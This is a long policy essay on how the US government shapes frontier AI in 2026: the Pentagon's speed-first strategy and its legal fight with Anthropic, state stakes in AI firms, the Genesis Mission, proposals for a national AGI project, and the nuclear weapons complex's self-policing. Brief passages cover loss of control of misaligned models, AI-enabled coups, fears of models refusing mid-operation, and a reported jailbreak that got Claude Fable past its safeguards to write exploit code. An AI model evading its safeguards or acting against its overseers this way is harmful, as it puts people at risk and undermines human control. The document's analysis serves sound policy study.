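The exemptions are most dangerous when the risk is losing control of an AI system. A model with goals its developers didn't intend has the same goals on a military network, where it may have access to weapons, intelligence and other classified systems. Armed forces test what they buy, but a ministry that fears its rival is ahead must decide for itself whether it is moving too fast, because no outside body has the authority to object.

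### The Pentagon's AI strategy

Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth set out an AI strategy for the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, in a six-page memorandum on 9 January 2026. *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (Department of War, 2026) describes military AI as a race that will last for the foreseeable future. Under the heading "Speed Wins", Hegseth ranks slowness as a greater risk than "imperfect alignment".

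He backed the ranking with procedures. Officials have to report every month how fast their main AI projects deploy. The newest models are to reach the forces within 30 days of public release, and a vendor's ability to meet that deadline is to be a primary criterion in future purchases. A new Barrier Removal Board meets monthly and can waive any requirement that isn't in a statute. Hegseth listed testing, evaluation and certification among the possible "blockers", along with slow contracting and hiring rules, and told staff to weigh risks "as if we were at war".

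Hegseth applied this ranking to all seven lead projects. It is sensible for much of what the Pentagon does. One project gives commercial chatbots to three million soldiers and civilian staff, and an assistant that sometimes drafts a poor memo does little harm. But another builds AI agents for battle management "from campaign planning to kill chain execution", and a third is about swarms.

The 30-day target is also relevant to the case for testing models before release. The Pentagon would have to finish its security checks and evaluations and install a model on its networks within a month of release. If outside evaluators began a three-month evaluation when the model came out, soldiers would be using it for the last two months of testing.

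As Hegseth worded the board's waiver power, the board could waive parts of the Pentagon's main rule on autonomous weapons, though his memorandum does not single out that rule. The rule, a 2023 directive, requires that commanders be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and that senior officials review some weapons before development. It doesn't ban autonomous weapons, and it is internal policy rather than statute.

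Hegseth also directed the Pentagon to use models without usage policies that "may limit lawful military applications", and gave officials 180 days, until early July, to put "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services. A developer that accepts the clause gives up its own limits and relies on the law instead. Some of that law is substantial, since the law of war applies to AI as to any other weapon, and the Constitution and surveillance statutes protect Americans. But legislators have exempted military uses from most of the law written specifically for AI, so the developer is left with rules that mostly predate the technology.

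### The dispute with Anthropic

Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 27 August 2026) gives the fullest account of what happened next, most of which neither side disputes.

Intelligence and defence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude in 2024 and got a special version, Claude Gov, in March 2025. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for military customers were looser than its commercial ones. They allowed offensive hacking and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but they always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon vetted the company for 18 months and, with those terms in force, cleared it to work on Top Secret projects.

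In autumn 2025 the Pentagon wanted to add Claude to GenAI.mil, its platform for commercial AI tools, and asked Anthropic to drop every restriction in favour of "all lawful uses". The company gave up most of them but kept its two prohibitions, on weapons and surveillance. On weapons, it argued that Claude wasn't yet reliable enough, given the consequences of a mistake. This was a claim about its own product, and better models could make it obsolete. On surveillance, it argued that AI makes possible a kind of monitoring that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude might gather more about Americans than its user intended. The first of these surveillance arguments is about what the law should be, and a software company has no special authority on that question.

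Amodei and Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, exchanged draft contract language from December until early March. Hegseth issued his January memorandum during these talks. On 24 February he met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", called the company's concerns understandable and said that other vendors had never raised them. Then he gave Anthropic until 5pm on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the government, or might use the Defense Production Act, a law for directing industry in emergencies, to make it supply Claude without the restrictions.

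Amodei announced on 26 February that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree. The next afternoon, before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, giving the Pentagon and others up to six months to phase them out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation and added that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. On 3 March he signed formal designations under two statutes. The following morning, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to an agreement.

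### Two statutes and two courts

Congress wrote both statutes to keep sabotaged technology out of government systems, but their wording differs, and challenges under each go to a different court.

| | Defence procurement law (10 U.S.C. § 3252) | Supply chain security law of 2018 (41 U.S.C. § 4713) |
|---|---|---|
| Who can pose the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What that party might do | sabotage, add malicious functions, or "otherwise subvert" a system | sabotage, add malicious functions, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
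| Where Anthropic sued | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) |
| Ruling | Designation unlawful, 27 August 2026 | Designation lawful, 25 September 2026 |

Judge Lin ruled first, and the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), dated 26 March, gave Anthropic its first win. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other designation. The judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the prospect of judges managing how the Pentagon obtained AI during an active war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. They accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm, and they sped up the case. For the time being, the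 Pentagon's own ban stayed in force while the wider government ban remained blocked, Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026) reported.

In August Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly everything. She held that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public criticism, and had denied it a hearing beforehand. She also held that the designation didn't fit the statute, and that the statute didn't let Hegseth forbid contractors from doing unrelated business with the company. The government's written rationale was a four-page memo by Michael, which warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a war. By the time of the ruling, the government no longer pressed its claim that the company had a back door. Neither side disputed that Anthropic can't change a deployed model, shut it down or read the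 Pentagon's prompts, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. Lin found that the government was left with only its distrust of the company.

Lin also thought the government's behaviour undercut its claim that Anthropic was a danger to national security. Officials had threatened to declare the company essential to national security days before they declared it a danger, and afterwards they kept discussing sensitive uses of its new model, Mythos. But she accepted that the Pentagon may choose whichever AI vendor it likes.

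Four weeks later, the appeals court reached the opposite result by two votes to one. In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had "ample support" for seeing a security risk. The majority read the 2018 law's verbs as requiring no bad intent. They took "manipulate" to mean controlling a product skilfully, so Anthropic's conduct mattered but its motives did not. They rejected the First Amendment claim because they concluded that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing a contract term, not for supporting AI regulation.

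The different wording explains some of this. An American company with security clearances is hard to call an "adversary", while "any person" covers everybody. But Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, read the 2018 law too as a defence against deceptive subversion. She objected that the majority's definition makes a supply-chain risk of any contractor able and willing to enforce a restriction that the Pentagon finds unreasonable. CCIA, a technology trade association that had supported Anthropic in court, makes the same complaint in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). Ordinary, openly stated licence terms now fall under a law against sabotage.

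The two courts also described the same events differently. Katsas cited occasions when Claude's restrictions had stopped it from doing what government users asked. The one such incident Lin described involved the Centers for Disease Control, which was using the ordinary commercial Claude. Some prompts failed, and Anthropic helped fix the problem. Katsas also cited a dispute over whether Anthropic's terms barred the use of Claude in an overseas military operation. According to Lin, an unnamed executive had questioned the use in a conversation with a software vendor, and Amodei then told the Pentagon that the company had no objection. Lin's account is more detailed and makes the Pentagon's fear look poorly supported. But the majority needed less proof, because it thought courts owe extra deference to a defence secretary's predictions about security.

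On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court would probably grant it, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. In August, Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* predicted that the government would appeal against Lin's ruling as well. For now the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own supply chain, but Lin has blocked the government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors.

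### Who decides what a soldier may do

The Pentagon's underlying argument deserves more respect than Lin gave its memo. In a democracy, elected leaders and the law decide when the state may use force or gather intelligence. Voters can remove a president and Congress can change a statute, but Anthropic is unelected. If one vendor may forbid lawful uses, so may the others. An operation that depended on software from five companies would then have to satisfy five usage policies, which might define "surveillance" or "autonomous" differently. A company with different politics could set different limits, which people who admire Anthropic's two might dislike.

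The practical worry is that commanders won't know during an operation what a model will do. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders suggested in December 2025 that the Pentagon could phone the company in real time to ask for an exception to one of its prohibitions. Anthropic may have meant this as flexibility, but no commander wants to make that call under fire. Anthropic also trains Claude to follow a written set of principles, which it calls a constitution, and an officer can't be sure in advance when those principles will make the model refuse. Katsas called the possibility of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" deeply sobering. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) speaks for the America First Policy Institute, the only outside group to back the Pentagon in the appeal. He grants that a company may criticise the government and turn down its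 business, and objects only to a vendor that takes the job and keeps control over lawful uses.

The government's lawyers also argued that courts are badly placed to second-guess such judgments. In a brief quoted by Law & Crime, they wrote that judicial deference is "at its apex" when a defence secretary predicts a threat. The Pentagon also denied wanting what Anthropic feared. Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict* reports that the military gave assurances that humans make the final decisions.

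Amodei said publicly that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier. On this view, Anthropic's two prohibitions were like the limits a manufacturer puts on an engine it hasn't tested at high altitude. The buyer can find a different engine but has no grounds to accuse the manufacturer of sabotage. If the military didn't want to use AI for mass surveillance of Americans, Anthropic could also fairly ask what the military would have lost by accepting that prohibition.

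The Pentagon answers that somebody would still have to interpret the prohibition, and it didn't want that to be Anthropic. This is a good reason to buy from another company, but it doesn't justify the designation. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic blames the designation for billions of dollars in lost business. If that is right, the designation cost the company at least ten times the most the Pentagon had agreed to pay it.

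The "any lawful use" clause would also not remove the danger that Katsas described. The prohibitions were contract terms that Anthropic had no technical means to enforce. A refusal in the middle of an operation would come from the model's training, and every leading developer trains its models to refuse some requests. To remove that risk, the Pentagon would have to demand a differently trained model or test the one it had for longer before relying on it, but Hegseth's strategy pushes towards less testing.

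### The price of a developer's own limit

In this dispute, the government tried to remove limits that a developer had imposed on itself, which goes well beyond declining to add government limits. It first threatened to compel the company and then punished it.

It is less clear whether the race caused this. Hegseth's memorandum links the two directly, since the "any lawful use" clause appears in a strategy whose opening page calls military AI a race. But when Trump and Hegseth announced the ban on 27 February, neither mentioned China or any other rival. They accused a "woke" company of seeking a veto over the armed forces. Armed forces disliked suppliers telling them how to use their equipment long before the AI race, and a government without a rival might have refused the terms too. Politics and wounded authority probably explain the severity of the punishment better than strategy does. If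 anything, the race should have made the Pentagon reluctant to lose a model whose abilities Hegseth had just called exquisite.

The prohibitions also had little to do with loss of control. One was about the state misusing AI against its own citizens, and the other was about giving a weapon to an unreliable system. So the case doesn't prove that the Pentagon would punish a developer for, say, refusing to deploy a model that had deceived its testers. Still, Hegseth's instruction to avoid usage policies that limit lawful military applications makes no exception for safety. A developer that wanted to keep a new model off weapons networks until it understood the model's goals would need a term much like the one that got Anthropic banned.

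Other developers can see what happened to Anthropic when it refused the Pentagon's terms. Hours after the Pentagon cut Anthropic off, OpenAI announced its own agreement to supply it, with what the two described as a layer of safety protections. Amodei dismissed this to his staff as "safety theater", though he was not a neutral judge of a competitor's contract. Whatever the protections are worth, the deal shows how little one company's refusal can prevent when another is ready to replace it the same day. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic in a personal capacity, but their employers did not join them.

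The government has not punished Anthropic consistently enough to deter every company from defying the Pentagon. Officials kept talking to Anthropic about Mythos, and the National Security Agency reportedly began using it in April, within two months of Trump's ban. A developer with a good enough model can evidently defy the Pentagon and remain useful to the rest of the government, though a weaker company with one large customer could not count on the same treatment. In June the administration itself used export controls to restrict two of Anthropic's models, so its dispute with the company in February was at least partly over who sets the limits.

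## When the government owns, funds or builds the AI

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic was between a customer and a supplier. A government can be more closely involved in the AI industry by buying shares in companies, taking a cut of their sales, running its own AI programmes or, as some people propose, building the most powerful system itself. The government then directly bears some of the burden of a safety rule, and the officials who enforce the rule work for that same government.

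| The government's role | Who would enforce a limit | What enforcing it would cost the government |
|---|---|---|
| Shareholder in Intel | Mainly the Commerce Department, which also received the shares | Part of the value of the shares |
| Taker of a cut from chip sales to China | Commerce, which licenses the sales | 25% of every sale it blocks |
| Part-owner of frontier developers (proposed) | The officials who decide on releases or, in one bill, a commission that votes the shares | Part of a much larger holding, and perhaps payments to voters |
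| Sponsor of the Genesis Mission | The Energy Department, which runs it | Its own deadlines |
| Builder of AGI (proposed) | The project's managers and a few people with security clearances | Its place in the race |

### Shares in Intel and a cut of Nvidia's sales

In August 2025 the US government agreed to pay $8.9 billion for 9.9 per cent of Intel, which makes chips but no frontier models. Intel said the money would come from federal awards it had already won but not yet received. The government got no board seat and no right to inside information, and it promised to vote with Intel's directors on almost everything. By spring 2026 the stake was worth about $36 billion, according to The Next Web's *US government's Intel stake jumps 300% to $36B*.

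A cap on AI training would reduce demand for chips. If it took a tenth off Intel's share price, the government's stake would lose $3.6 billion on paper, about 240 times CAISI's budget for this year. No official would lose a bonus, and Intel makes few of the chips that train frontier models, so the pressure is mostly political. Trump has boasted about the Intel deal and joked that he "should be a stockbroker", so he won't welcome a rule that lowers the share price.

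The federal government's deal with Intel may not survive in its present form. An Intel shareholder has sued, claiming that the board gave in to "extortionary threats" and had no authority to issue the stock (Berg, 2026, *Intel Caved To Feds' 'Extortionary' Stock Demand, Suit Says*). Laura Taylor-Kale, a former Pentagon official, counted about 30 such federal deals by July. In *Trump administration's dealing in companies is on shaky ground* (2026), she supports public stakes in defence supply chains but wants Congress to write the rules against conflicts of interest that the administration has not written.

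The government's cut of chip sales creates a sharper conflict, because the government earns money only when it permits the sales. In August 2025 Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15 per cent of their revenue from certain chips made for China, a few months after the administration had barred sales of Nvidia's version. Trump later allowed Nvidia to sell a more powerful chip, the H200, in China. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told lawmakers that Trump first asked for 50 per cent of the proceeds and that they settled on 25, according to *Trump initially demanded 50% of Nvidia's China chip sales, CEO says* (Cameron, 2026).

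The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, so the administration collects its share of chip sales to China as a tariff on imports. HotHardware's *Trump Outlines 25% Tariff On Advanced AMD And NVIDIA AI Chips* explains that chips made in Taiwan have to enter the United States for testing before they go on to China. Axios' *Trump imposes 25% tariff on some semiconductors, including Nvidia chips* (2026) describes the tariff as largely a condition for sales that Washington used to ban.

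By May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved the sale of 879,868 chips of this class to companies with Chinese ties, about a quarter of what Nvidia and AMD had requested. Huamani and Rugaber (2026), in *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports*, note that the buyers include Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu, which the Pentagon has linked to the Chinese military. If each chip sold for $25,000, the government's share would be about $5.5 billion.

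A government in a race should guard its export controls more carefully than any other rule, though they don't count as restraint here. Matt Pottinger, Trump's former adviser on Asia, told Congress that the sales would hurt America in the race. If an administration sells exceptions to a rule that helps it compete, it has little reason to protect a safety rule that could slow it down.

The evidence that the administration adopted the policy for the money is weak, though. An analyst told Fortune (2025) that it had already offered the first licences as part of a trade truce and added the 15 per cent afterwards. Also, few H200s reached China at first. *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026) reported that a Commerce official told Congress in July that shipments were trivial. The first limited deliveries came in August, under import permits that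 Beijing grants case by case.

### A stake in the developers

On 5 June 2026 Trump said the government might take shares in companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Sam Altman had first suggested the idea to him in early 2025, according to *Former AI czar calls Sanders' proposal for government equity a 'stupidity tax'* (Ma, 2026). By early July OpenAI was proposing to give the government a 5 per cent stake and hoped other developers would do the same. The talks were very preliminary, and a deal would probably need an act of Congress, according to Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor*.

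While OpenAI was making this offer, the White House was deciding when the company could release its most powerful models widely. Under the deal, the government would have been setting the release date of a product it partly owned. Investors were then discussing a valuation of $1 trillion, at which a 5 per cent stake would be worth $50 billion. A delay that cut the company's value by 4 per cent would cost the government $2 billion.

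The government already has a financial interest in every profitable company because it taxes corporate profits at 21 per cent. But OpenAI expects to lose money for years, so tax revenue from its profits is probably years away. Shares, by contrast, can lose value on the day a regulator announces a delay. Voters would see the loss too if the shares funded benefits for American households, as Trump and Altman suggested. Trump hoped that sharing the proceeds would make AI more popular.

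Senator Bernie Sanders wants public ownership for the opposite reason. His bill would make AI companies with annual sales above $200 million pay a one-time tax of half their stock into a public fund. A seven-member commission would vote the shares, and his office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* says the commission would block decisions that hurt the public. The fund could not sell its shares or bail companies out. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) gives the bill little chance in a Republican Congress.

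The best argument that government ownership helps with restraint is that an owner with half the votes can question the managers and tell them to stop, while a regulator has to find out what a company is doing, write a rule and defend it in court. Owning several competitors would also let the government slow them all at once, without the antitrust waiver that Amodei asked for in September. The American Action Forum's *AI*, a briefing from a free-market think tank, treats this as the main danger. It argues that government directors would manage the whole industry instead of making each company compete, and that innovation would slow. Someone who wants frontier AI development to slow down could see that as a reason to support government ownership.

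But how cautiously the votes are used would depend on the commissioners who cast them. The president would nominate the commissioners from a bipartisan list supplied by Congress, and the Senate would confirm them. Sanders promises an annual payment of more than $1,000 to every American, which would take about $350 billion a year in dividends, more than seven times Anthropic's annualised revenue in May. Commissioners who slowed the companies down would delay these payments to voters.

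Smaller stakes give the government less control but don't remove the conflict. A 5 per cent stake in OpenAI would not let the government overrule anyone, and when it took a stake in Intel, it gave up the votes and information that ownership normally brings. Congress could get the same information from every developer by passing a disclosure law, without the government buying shares.

Norway shows that a state can own an industry and still regulate it strictly. It holds two-thirds of the oil company Equinor, and in 2004 it put offshore safety under an agency separate from the one that manages its oil resources. Its oil wealth goes into a fund that invests only abroad, so Norwegian safety rules barely affect the fund's value. But Norway was not racing anyone for oil, and neither the OpenAI proposal nor the Sanders bill would keep public money out of the companies the government regulates.

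### The Genesis Mission

In November 2025, Trump signed an executive order launching the Genesis Mission, the federal government's largest AI programme for science. The order compares the effort to the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. It directs the Energy Department to connect its supercomputers, its 17 national laboratories and the government's scientific data into one system. Researchers are to use the system to train models for particular sciences and to build AI agents that propose hypotheses and run experiments, some in robotic laboratories. The department had 270 days to show the system working on at least one problem. The mission's scope includes fusion energy, new materials and nuclear weapons research.

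The order requires the department to vet users, protect classified and proprietary data, and follow cybersecurity and export rules. It doesn't require anyone to test a model for dangerous abilities or unintended goals before scientists connect it to a laboratory, and it requires no outside approval. The department reports once a year on the system's progress, partnerships and results. If a test showed an agent behaving strangely, the official responsible for halting the work would also be responsible for meeting the deadline.

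This matters little for most of the programme. For example, a model that predicts how plasma moves inside a fusion reactor has no opportunity to escape human control. The department also knows more than any company about some misuse risks, and its nuclear weapons agency helped Anthropic build a filter that detects questions about making a nuclear bomb. The frontier systems it uses come mostly from companies. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI were among 24 organisations that signed up to the programme in December 2025.

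The Genesis Mission brings data, computing power and leading companies together under the US Department of Energy. This would make it easier to start a later state-led or state-owned project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most tasks. The mission is not itself such a project. Solstice, the biggest supercomputer the department announced in 2025, was to have 100,000 advanced Nvidia chips, and xAI already had a larger cluster.

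### The case for one project

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made 32 recommendations. The first was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" for racing to AGI. Leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies would get multiyear contracts, and their orders would get the Pentagon's highest priority rating, so suppliers would fill them first. The commission attached no safety condition and offered little evidence that China had such a project.

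Leopold Aschenbrenner had made a fuller argument five months earlier in *Situational Awareness*. He predicted that the government would take charge of AGI by 2027 or 2028, probably by working with the laboratories as it does with defence contractors, not by formally seizing them. He argued that a start-up cannot protect its secrets from Chinese intelligence, and that decisions about a technology this powerful belong with an elected president and a military chain of command, not with a chief executive who answers to investors. He also argued that whoever is in charge when AI begins to improve itself must be able to give up some of the lead to work on safety.

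Only the last reason bears on restraint, and it has merit. A company that pauses alone falls behind its American competitors. A merged project would have none, so it could pause for three months and still keep most of an eight-month lead over China. It could also keep its best models off the market, so that Chinese companies couldn't distill them. Theoretical models of races also support merging, since they usually find less risk with fewer competitors.

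This time would help only if the project used it for safety, which the plan doesn't require. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in 2025 that a project funded at the Manhattan Project's share of the economy could train a model with about 10,000 times the computation of GPT-4 by the end of 2027. The funding that creates a lead would also let the project develop AI faster, as the review commission asked.

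The Manhattan Project began out of fear of a German bomb, but it did not slow down when American investigators in Europe found documents late in 1944 showing that Germany was nowhere near one. One physicist, Joseph Rotblat, left the project on grounds of conscience. Everyone else carried on, partly because the war with Japan continued.

Another argument for public ownership, which doesn't rely on a race, is that it would remove the pressure to make a profit. In August 2026 the security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan E. Sanders proposed that the government take over OpenAI and Anthropic if investors abandon them (Schneier and Sanders 2026, *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*). Under their plan, the laboratories would become public agencies under congressional oversight, with limits on the resources that go into training.

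That is restraint high on the ladder, and the state would impose it on itself. But it depends on a collapse that has not happened. Anthropic's annualised revenue had reached about $47 billion by May, according to *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Schneier and Sanders also regard AGI as fanciful, whereas a president who believed that AGI would decide the contest with China would have no reason to buy two of the world's best laboratories and then limit their training.

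### Rivals, secrecy and concentrated power

In *Should there be just one western AGI project?* (December 2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought doubted that merging the American laboratories would reduce racing overall. A merger would end the competition between the laboratories, but it would also signal to China that the US regarded AGI as decisive, and China might respond with a project of its own. Hadshar and Davidson were also unsure whether a merger would improve security, because a single organisation is easier to guard than several but would attract the best spies sooner.

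*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, also warns that China might sabotage the data centres, and is blunter about it than Katzke and Futerman. Schmidt had called for more military spending on AI, so this objection did not come only from people who oppose competing with China.

Hadshar and Davidson's strongest objection to a single project was that it would remove a check on power at home. Several companies with similar models can check each other. If one trained its AI to favour a particular politician, the others could expose it and their systems could help resist. In a 2025 paper on AI-enabled coups, Davidson and other researchers argued that people who want to seize power have always needed soldiers, officials and engineers, many of whom might refuse. AI systems could do that work and would obey whoever set their instructions. A few people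 at the head of a secret project might also have abilities that nobody else could match.

David Sacks has a similar worry. He thinks government ownership would accelerate a fusion of corporate and state power, and that beating China would be no victory if America ended up with Chinese-style social control. Sacks is one of Washington's leading advocates of racing, so his view suggests that distrust of state power may do more than fear of misaligned AI to prevent a government AGI project.

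Barnett and Scher advise against a US national project in their 2025 research agenda for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned that misaligned AI could cause human extinction. The project would have to stay ahead of China, stop its models from leaking, avoid a war, keep control of a superintelligence and prevent its own leaders from abusing it, and they argue that failure at any one of these could be catastrophic. They want governments to build the means to halt dangerous AI development everywhere instead. Their argument is strongest if superintelligence is near, but that assumption also makes people want the project.

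All these dangers are harder to manage if nobody outside the project can see them. Inspectors general, the watchdogs inside federal departments, could investigate, but Trump dismissed about 17 of them in January 2025. Courts often dismiss cases when the government invokes state secrets. Jacob Coxon was free to warn the public when he left Anthropic, but a scientist on a classified project could go to prison for describing the evidence behind such a warning.

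A few members of Congress would still have clearances, but they may not restrain the programme. From 1946 to 1977 the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy had a legal right to full information about America's nuclear programme, which it mostly used to demand a bigger one. Its chairman, Brien McMahon, lobbied President Truman to build the hydrogen bomb. Members who choose to sit on such a committee often believe in the programme, and secrecy prevents their opponents from checking them.

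### How the nuclear weapons complex policed itself

The American nuclear weapons complex is the longest test of a state regulating a dangerous technology that it builds itself. The Atomic Energy Commission set the safety rules for its own weapons plants. In 1974 Congress gave oversight of civilian reactors to a separate regulator, but the agency that ran the weapons plants kept regulating them, and it became part of the Energy Department in 1977. Federal workplace inspectors had no authority over most of the work. The department also maintained that the hazardous waste law did not apply to it.

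Hanford, in Washington state, made about two-thirds of the plutonium in the American stockpile. In its early years its chemical plants released roughly 700,000 curies of radioactive iodine into the air, compared with fewer than 30 from the Three Mile Island accident. Operators deliberately released about 8,000 curies of Hanford's total in one night in December 1949, a few months after the first Soviet nuclear test, because the military wanted to learn how to detect Soviet plutonium plants from the air. People living downwind did not find out until 1986, when the Department of Energy made thousands of pages of documents public under public pressure.

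Waste was a slower problem. Hanford's managers stored it in 177 underground tanks, and the early ones were designed to last about 20 years. About a third have leaked or are suspected of leaking, and about a million gallons have gone into the soil. The Department of Energy estimated in 2022 that the remaining clean-up would cost between $300 billion and $640 billion.

At Rocky Flats, near Denver, workers shaped plutonium into the cores of warheads. Fires in 1957 and 1969 spread contamination, and leaking drums of plutonium-laced oil polluted the ground. Scientists from outside the plant, not its own staff, found plutonium in the soil beyond its fence. On 6 June 1989 more than 70 agents from the FBI and the Environmental Protection Agency raided the plant, which belonged to another part of the government, the Energy Department. Rockwell, the contractor that ran the plant, pleaded guilty to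 environmental crimes in 1992 and paid $18.5 million. Prosecutors charged no one at the Energy Department, though some grand jurors wanted them to.

Three weeks after the raid, the energy secretary, James Watkins, a retired admiral, admitted that his department had treated weapons production and a safe environment as incompatible goals. Hegseth similarly ranked speed above concerns about imperfect alignment, but Watkins was admitting a mistake.

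Outsiders gained authority in stages:

- In 1983, after a local newspaper asked for the records, the department disclosed that its Y-12 plant in Tennessee had lost some two million pounds of mercury while making material for hydrogen bombs. Environmental groups sued, and in 1984 a federal judge ruled that the hazardous waste law did cover the plant.
- In 1988 Congress created the independent safety board, which can only advise.
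- In 1989 Washington state and the Environmental Protection Agency signed an agreement with the department that set deadlines for cleaning up Hanford.
- In 1992 Congress let states fine federal plants for breaking hazardous waste law, months after the Supreme Court had ruled that they couldn't.

Most of this came as the Cold War was ending, which supports the view that a state accepts limits on its own programme when it stops fearing its rival. But the end of the rivalry was only one of several causes. A judge issued the 1984 ruling in the middle of President Reagan's military build-up, at the request of citizens who had learned a secret. The Chernobyl disaster of 1986 also frightened officials into reviewing their own reactors.

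The limits hampered the programme. Rocky Flats stopped making warhead cores in 1989 and never resumed, and the United States went for decades without a plant that could make them in quantity. It could do without one because it had more than 20,000 warheads. A state eight months ahead in AI would have no such stockpile to fall back on.

The people in charge might be more careful with AI because losing control of it would hurt them too, whereas contamination mostly hurt workers and neighbours. The Manhattan Project gives this some support. Its physicists worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and before testing the bomb they did calculations that satisfied them it could not. But they had well-understood physics to calculate with, and AI researchers have nothing comparable.

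Later experience was less reassuring, even though the danger threatened the government itself. From the mid-1970s, engineers at Sandia, the laboratory responsible for warheads' electrical systems, warned that some older weapons on alert aircraft might detonate in a fire or a crash. The Air Force resisted changes, partly because of the cost. It kept one type of nuclear missile on alert bombers until June 1990, shortly after the directors of the weapons laboratories publicly warned the Senate of the danger.

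In 1996 the Energy Department decided that an outside regulator should take over nuclear safety at its sites, and it ran pilot projects with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. It dropped the plan in 1999 and still writes the nuclear safety rules for its own weapons plants.

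## The 2026 US restrictions on Anthropic and OpenAI models

The weapons plants show how badly a state can police its own programme. But the frontier AI developers were still private companies in 2026, and within two weeks that June the Trump administration forced Anthropic to take its best models off the market, then asked OpenAI to withhold a new model from most customers. These actions are the strongest evidence against the claim that a government racing for AI dominance won't restrain its own leading companies.

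### From Mythos to the executive order

In April Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so good at finding security flaws in software that the company thought it too risky to distribute widely. It shared the model with a limited group of companies and institutions, Fortune (2026) reports. Anthropic set this limit itself, but the announcement led officials to ask whether they should have a say in the next such decision.

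Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, raised the idea of vetting new models "just like an FDA drug", according to an analysis in Just Security. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that by late May Trump was ready to sign an executive order on frontier models and the White House had invited AI executives to the Oval Office. Trump pulled the draft hours before the ceremony over concerns that it could slow American companies in their race with China.

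Officials originally planned to ask for 90 days with each new model. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* (2026) cites press reports that cutting this to 30 was critical to calming the industry. If a developer waits for the review to end before releasing a model, a 90-day review would use up more than a third of an eight-month lead, and a 30-day review about an eighth. So the rival delayed this measure and company lobbying helped to shrink it, much as the pessimistic view predicts.

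On 2 June, Trump signed a nearly identical order, Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It is mostly about defending government systems, hospitals and banks against hackers. Trump also told security agencies to develop a classified benchmark of frontier models' hacking ability, which the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), America's electronic intelligence service, uses to decide which models count as covered. A developer may then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners", whom the developer and officials choose together. Trump added that nothing in this part of the order authorised mandatory licensing.

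He didn't define "trusted partner" or set a date by which everybody else should get the model. The *Chokepoint State* essay points out that a developer and the government could agree to keep a model among favoured partners indefinitely. The agencies had 60 days to work out the details with the companies, but they needed the details within ten.

### Eighteen days of controls

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of one new model. It gave Claude Mythos 5 to a small number of trusted partners for defensive security work and released Claude Fable 5 to the public with extra safeguards. These included classifiers, smaller AI systems that detect and block requests related to hacking. Anthropic set the classifiers to block many harmless requests too, so that a user who got slightly past them would still be some way from anything dangerous.

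Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, found a jailbreak for Fable, a way of prompting the model that gets round its safeguards. Fable then identified several software flaws for them and in one case wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised concerns with the White House, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*. According to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, an official said the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release.

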